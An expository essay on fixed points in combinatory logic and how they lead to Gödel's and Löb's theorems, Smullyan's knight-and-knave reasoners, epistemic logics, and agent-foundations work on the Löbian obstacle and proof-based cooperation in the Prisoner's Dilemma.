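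The set theorist Thomas Jech describes a different system of combinators, one of which decides equality. The argument shows that such a system cannot have a recipe as general as the one for S and K, which guarantees fixed points.

In the forest of S and K, an ideal bird might still succeed if it heard a code for the expression instead of the bird itself. A bird cannot see how another bird is built, but it can take a code number apart. For example, let S be 1, K be 2, and the two brackets be 3 and 4. Then SKK has the code 122, and SK(KK) has the code 123224. Write ⌜X⌝ for the number bird that stands for the code of X. An ideal bird J would have to satisfy

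J⌜X⌝ = K if X = K, and J⌜X⌝ = KI otherwise.

Fixed points also rule out J, but the proof needs a version of the fixed-point theorem for codes: for any bird A, there is an expression X such that X = A⌜X⌝.

A machine can take the code of any expression X and work out the code of X⌜X⌝, the expression in which X hears its own code. S and K can do whatever a machine can do, so some bird D does this:

D⌜X⌝ = ⌜X⌜X⌝⌝.

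Let U be an expression for the bird that composes A with D, so that Ux = A(Dx), and let X = U⌜U⌝. Then

X = A(D⌜U⌝) = A⌜U⌜U⌝⌝ = A⌜X⌝.

Let A be the bird that turns a code c into "not Jc". The theorem gives an expression X that equals "not J⌜X⌝". If X equals K, then J⌜X⌝ equals K, so X equals KI. If X does not equal K, then J⌜X⌝ equals KI, so X equals K. Both cases are impossible, since K and KI are different birds. Therefore there is no ideal bird, and no computer program can do what it would do.

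Gödel's theorem follows from the fact that no machine can decide every equation of the form X = K. If such an equation is true, a finite calculation with the rules for S and K will show it. Suppose a formal system could prove every true statement of the form "X is not K" and no false ones. A machine could then decide any equation X = K by running the calculation and a search for a proof of "X is not K" side by side until one of them succeeded. Since no machine can do this, a formal system that proves no false statements of this form cannot prove some true statement of the same form.

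The same construction produces one. Let A be a bird that, on hearing ⌜Y⌝, searches the system's proofs one by one for a proof that Y is not K. It answers K if it finds one and otherwise searches forever. Take an expression X with X = A⌜X⌝. If the system proved that X is not K, A would find the proof and X would be K, so the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, the search never ends and X is not K. The statement "X is not K" is therefore true but unprovable, just as G sings without being a nightingale.

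## How do sage birds lead to Löb's theorem and to agents that reason about themselves?

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the claim that G is not provable. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that is equivalent to the claim that H *is* provable. It seems that H could be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), Löb proved that H is provable. His first version dealt only with H, but the journal's referee suggested a more general statement, now called Löb's theorem.

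□P means "the sentence P is provable in the system". Löb's theorem is that if a system containing basic arithmetic proves □P → P, it also proves P. Since H is equivalent to □H, the system proves □H → H, so it also proves H.

The formula □P → P means that if the system proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this formula only for sentences P that it already proves, even if everything it proves is true.

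For example, let P be 0 = 1. Since P is false, □P → P amounts to "the system does not prove 0 = 1", which means the system is consistent. So if a system proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. Therefore no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The proof

The proof needs three facts about provability, which hold for any sentences Q and R.

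1. If the system proves Q, it also proves □Q.
2. The system proves □(Q → R) → (□Q → □R).
3. The system proves □Q → □□Q.

Fact 1 holds because the system can check any particular proof. Fact 2 holds because a proof of Q → R and a proof of Q together give a proof of R. Fact 3 means the system can itself carry out the reasoning behind fact 1.

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence C that is equivalent to □C → P, or "If this sentence is provable, then P." (C and P are sentences here, not birds.)

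| Line | What the system proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | assumption |
| 2 | C ↔ (□C → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(C → (□C → P)) | line 2, fact 1 |
| 4 | □C → □(□C → P) | line 3, fact 2 |
| 5 | □C → (□□C → □P) | line 4, fact 2 |
| 6 | □C → □□C | fact 3 |
| 7 | □C → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □C → P | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | C | lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □C | line 9, fact 1 |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

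If you erase the boxes, you get Curry's paradox. C becomes "If this sentence is true, then P", and line 1 becomes P → P, which is always true, so the argument proves any P. With the boxes, supposing that C is provable shows only that P is provable (line 7), and you need the assumption on line 1 to get from there to P. Löb closed his paper with the paradox in English, again at the referee's suggestion.

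*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a puzzle that shows how easy it is to misread the theorem. In ordinary logic, if assuming Q lets you prove R, then Q → R is a theorem. Applying this rule to Löb's theorem seems to give (□P → P) → P. If P is the statement 2 = 1 and is not provable, then □P is false, so □P → P is true, and the formula implies that 2 = 1.

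The mistake is at line 10. Löb's theorem requires the system to *prove* □P → P. If you only assume □P → P, C follows from your assumption, but the system has not proved C, so you can't use fact 1 to conclude □C.

### The Y combinator with quotation marks

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, described Löb's theorem as essentially the Y combinator with an extra level of quotation:

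Y f = g g, where g = λs.f(s s)

löb f = g "g", where g = λs.f(s "s").

The first line is the sage from the forest, with g as the bird Lf. We can read the second line by treating proofs as programs. A proof of Q → R is a program that turns any proof of Q into a proof of R. Quotation marks turn a program into its text, so a proof of □P is the text of a proof of P.

- f is the proof of □P → P. It takes the text of a proof of P and returns a proof of P.
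- s is the text of some program, and s "s" is the text of that program applied to its own text.
- g builds s "s" and gives it to f.
- g "g" is g applied to its own text.

So g "g" gives the same result as f applied to the text of g "g". The previous section used an expression of the same form, X = A⌜X⌝, to rule out the ideal bird.

Applying a proof to its own quoted text is harder than applying a bird to itself. A bird can hear any bird's name, including its own, so ss always makes sense, but a proof of Q → R can be applied only to a proof of Q. If s proves C, its text is a proof of □C. For s "s" to prove P, C has to be equivalent to □C → P, and we need the diagonal lemma to show that such a sentence exists.

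The rest of the construction matches the table. The program g is the proof of □C → P on line 8. Line 9 treats it as a proof of C, line 10 quotes it, and line 11 applies g to "g".

The computer scientist Neel Krishnaswami had made the comparison six years earlier, in the blog post *Löb's theorem is almost Y combinator* (2016). He wrote the proof as a program in a small language that labels quoted expressions with boxes. Erasing the boxes leaves exactly Curry's Y. He added that he had not proved anything about the language, such as its consistency.

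Unlike Löb's construction, Y can be applied to any f. It finds a fixed point even for the identity bird I, although the calculation of YI never ends. The logical counterpart of I is the proof of P → P, which exists for every P. If logic had a Y, Y could turn that proof into a proof of P, and every sentence would be a theorem. Löb's construction avoids this because it requires a proof of □P → P, which most sentences don't have.

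### Could the proof refer to itself instead?

Soares was replying to *Open technical problem*, a post in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked for a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem. Critch found the sentence C cumbersome and suspected others did too. Documents such as bylaws often refer to themselves, but single sentences rarely do. So he wanted a proof that refers to itself as a whole, much like a quine, which is a program that prints its own source code. It would go roughly like this: "This proof proves P. So P is provable. But □P → P, so P."

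Soares objected that the opening step assumes what it is meant to prove. A proof cannot check itself line by line, because it would need a line for each of its own lines plus a few more for the conclusion. It has to refer to itself indirectly, usually through Löb's theorem. Similarly, the expression Yf equals f(Yf), but no finite expression is identical, letter for letter, to f applied to that expression. A proof can likewise refer to another proof of the same conclusion, but it cannot contain itself. In Soares's view, the usual proof already refers to itself as much as any proof can, since g "g" contains a reference to the whole.

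Critch agreed that his proof would need much of the same machinery and more. He expected sceptics to call it harder and less efficient than the usual proof, and expected to agree with them. He still wanted it for readers such as lawyers, who are used to documents that refer to themselves. I think both were right, because Soares was asking whether the mathematics could be simpler and Critch was asking whether it could be easier to understand.

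### Smullyan's reasoners

Smullyan had made the theorem intuitive in his own way, by replacing formal systems with people who reason. He published the idea in a conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves*, a year after the bird book, and expanded it into *Forever Undecided* in 1987. Belief takes the place of proof, so □P now means "the reasoner will believe P". The puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

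Suppose a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor is what Smullyan calls conceited, which means he thinks he is never wrong (he believes □P → P for every P). He reasons that if the native is a knave, the statement is false, so he will come to believe that the native is a knight. Because he thinks he is never wrong, he infers that the native would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. So he concludes that the native is a knight. That makes the statement false, so the native is a knave and the visitor is wrong.

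Löb's theorem appears as a story about a spa. A reasoner with rheumatism is told by his doctor that the island's cure is psychological and will work if he believes it will. He trusts the doctor but has no reason to think he will ever believe that the cure will work. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

The doctor supplies line 1 of the proof and the native supplies line 2, with C as "the native is a knight". The reasoner can work through the rest.

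- If he comes to believe that the native is a knight, he will believe what the native said. He will also notice that he believes the native is a knight, and so he will believe that the cure will work.
- By the doctor's word, it will then work. So if he ever believes that the native is a knight, the cure will work.
- That is just what the native said, so the native is a knight.
- Now he does believe that the native is a knight, so he believes that the cure will work.

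If the doctor was right, it does work.

On Löb's Island, for any sentence P, some native will say to a visitor, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then P." This is much like the second law of Curry's forest, with belief added. Henkin's question becomes a native who says, "You will believe that I am a knight", and he turns out to be a knight. A native who says, "You will never believe that I'm a knave" is a knave. The visitor believes that if he believes the native is a knave, then the native is one. By Löb's theorem, the visitor comes to believe that the native is a knave, which makes the native's statement false.

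Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he believes □P → P only when he already believes P. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that reasoners who obey the three facts, and for whom a sentence like C always exists, are modest. A modest reasoner who believes he is consistent is inconsistent. *Forever Undecided* shows that a modest reasoner can never decide whether he is consistent if he is in fact consistent, knows that he is modest, and believes everything he believes he believes.

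### Are the usual logics of knowledge safe?

Philosophers and game theorists often use logics in which everything an agent knows is true and the agent knows that he knows it. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) takes up Smullyan's problem and asks what happens when such agents can also consider sentences like C.

Applying Löb's theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief makes them inconsistent. In the logic of knowledge, □P means "the agent knows P", and □P → P is an axiom for every P, so Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. The logic of belief, where □P means "the agent believes P", makes the weaker assumption that nobody believes a contradiction. But "I do not believe that 0 = 1" is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem the agent believes that 0 = 1.

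Defenders of these logics could exclude sentences like C from the language. Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences, and that common knowledge, a standard notion in game theory, is already self-referential, since a fact is common knowledge when it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. The comparison is weak because the standard logics remain consistent when common knowledge is added. C causes trouble because it mentions itself in the "if" part of a conditional, and common knowledge does not.

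Ahrenbach proposes two new logics without the axiom that an agent who believes something believes that he believes it, or the matching axiom for knowledge. This removes fact 3 and blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. However, both logics keep the axiom that whatever is known is true, and with a sentence like C, this is enough to prove any P by a shorter argument that doesn't use fact 3. Suppose the agent knows C. Then C is true, so □C → P, and therefore P. This proves □C → P, which is equivalent to C. In both logics the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so □C holds, and P follows. This is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. So these logics are consistent only if they too exclude sentences like C.

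### Trusting a successor

Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research, studies idealized agents mathematically. One of its problems comes directly from Löb's theorem. Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains the problem with an imaginary AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove the action will have good consequences. The AI is considering whether to build a successor, Deep Thought 2.0, that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs.

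The first machine cannot predict what the second will do, because it cannot find all the same proofs. It can establish only that its successor will prove each action good before taking it. To approve the successor, it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, this means proving □P → P for sentences P that it has not proved, which Löb's theorem rules out. The problem remains if the successor uses a stronger system.

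Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarizes their result, an agent can trust only reasoners with strictly weaker systems than its own. Each successor would then have to be weaker than the agent that built it, even though it was meant to be an improvement.

A reader of LaVictoire's introduction suggested letting the machine assume that its own reasoning is reliable. LaVictoire replied that a system with its own consistency as an axiom is inconsistent, again by Löb's theorem. Other readers proposed that the machine instead act if it can prove "if my system is consistent, this is good". That avoids the contradiction but still does not let the machine trust a successor with a stronger system.

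Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some settings, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. Too much trust is also dangerous. Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* describes the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent can put off a task forever because it always trusts its next version to do it.

### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

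When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates. If each ran the other instead, neither would ever finish, much like the direct translation of Y into JavaScript. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both do, just as the spa cure works if you believe in it. This shows that □P → P, and the programs can prove this implication by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so both cooperate.

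The two programs need not be identical, as long as both follow FairBot's rule. If its proof system proves only truths, FairBot defects against any program that always defects, because it will never prove that such a program will cooperate.

This version of FairBot is an idealization, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch studied a version that only checks proofs up to a certain length. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two such programs cooperate if the limit is large enough. You might have expected both to reach the limit without finding a proof and defect, since each has to prove something about a search as long as its own.

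### Do real agents reason by proof?

A reader of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* objected that nothing in AI or cognitive science suggests that agents work by deduction. Another reader asked why a problem had to be solvable in pure logic before anyone could solve it in working code. LaVictoire replied to the second reader that it makes sense to start with cases that are easy to analyze, and that many results survive in more realistic settings. Critch's theorem is an example.

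That answers the worry about unlimited computing power better than the worry about deduction. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post introducing his paper with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky admitted that the paper's approach was very far from how a realistic AI would work. In particular, its methods do not carry over to probabilities, because new evidence can make a likely claim unlikely, whereas a proof remains valid however much you learn later.

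He defended the work by comparing it to chess. A description of a perfect player with infinite computing power is far from a practical chess program, but someone who could not give even that description would be confused about the game. He also argued that an AI that rewrites itself many times needs something like proof, because even a small chance of disaster at each step adds up.

One critic answered that a self-improving AI could be modeled in so many ways that work on any one model would probably be irrelevant. I find this the stronger objection, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks that do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. The obstacle does apply to some designs, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change useful. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a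 personal research note, reports that the obstacle had no fully satisfactory solution as of 2026.

### Did the birds influence this research?

Smullyan's reasoners have had some influence. Ahrenbach starts from the 1986 paper and adopts the idea of a modest agent. Much of the discussion of Löb's theorem in AI took place on the forum LessWrong. One reader there could not follow Yudkowsky's cartoon guide to the theorem, turned to *Forever Undecided*, and recommended it to others.

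Traces of *To Mock a Mockingbird* are harder to find. Soares's guide recommends a series of fixed-point exercises that the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant helped publish on the Alignment Forum in 2018, and quotes his advice to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems". One set of exercises goes from Cantor's diagonal argument through quines to the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Tarski, without mentioning birds or Smullyan. Soares and Krishnaswami also compare Löb's theorem with Y without mentioning sage birds. Smullyan's book and agent foundations share a fixed-point construction, but these researchers seem to have learned it from other sources.
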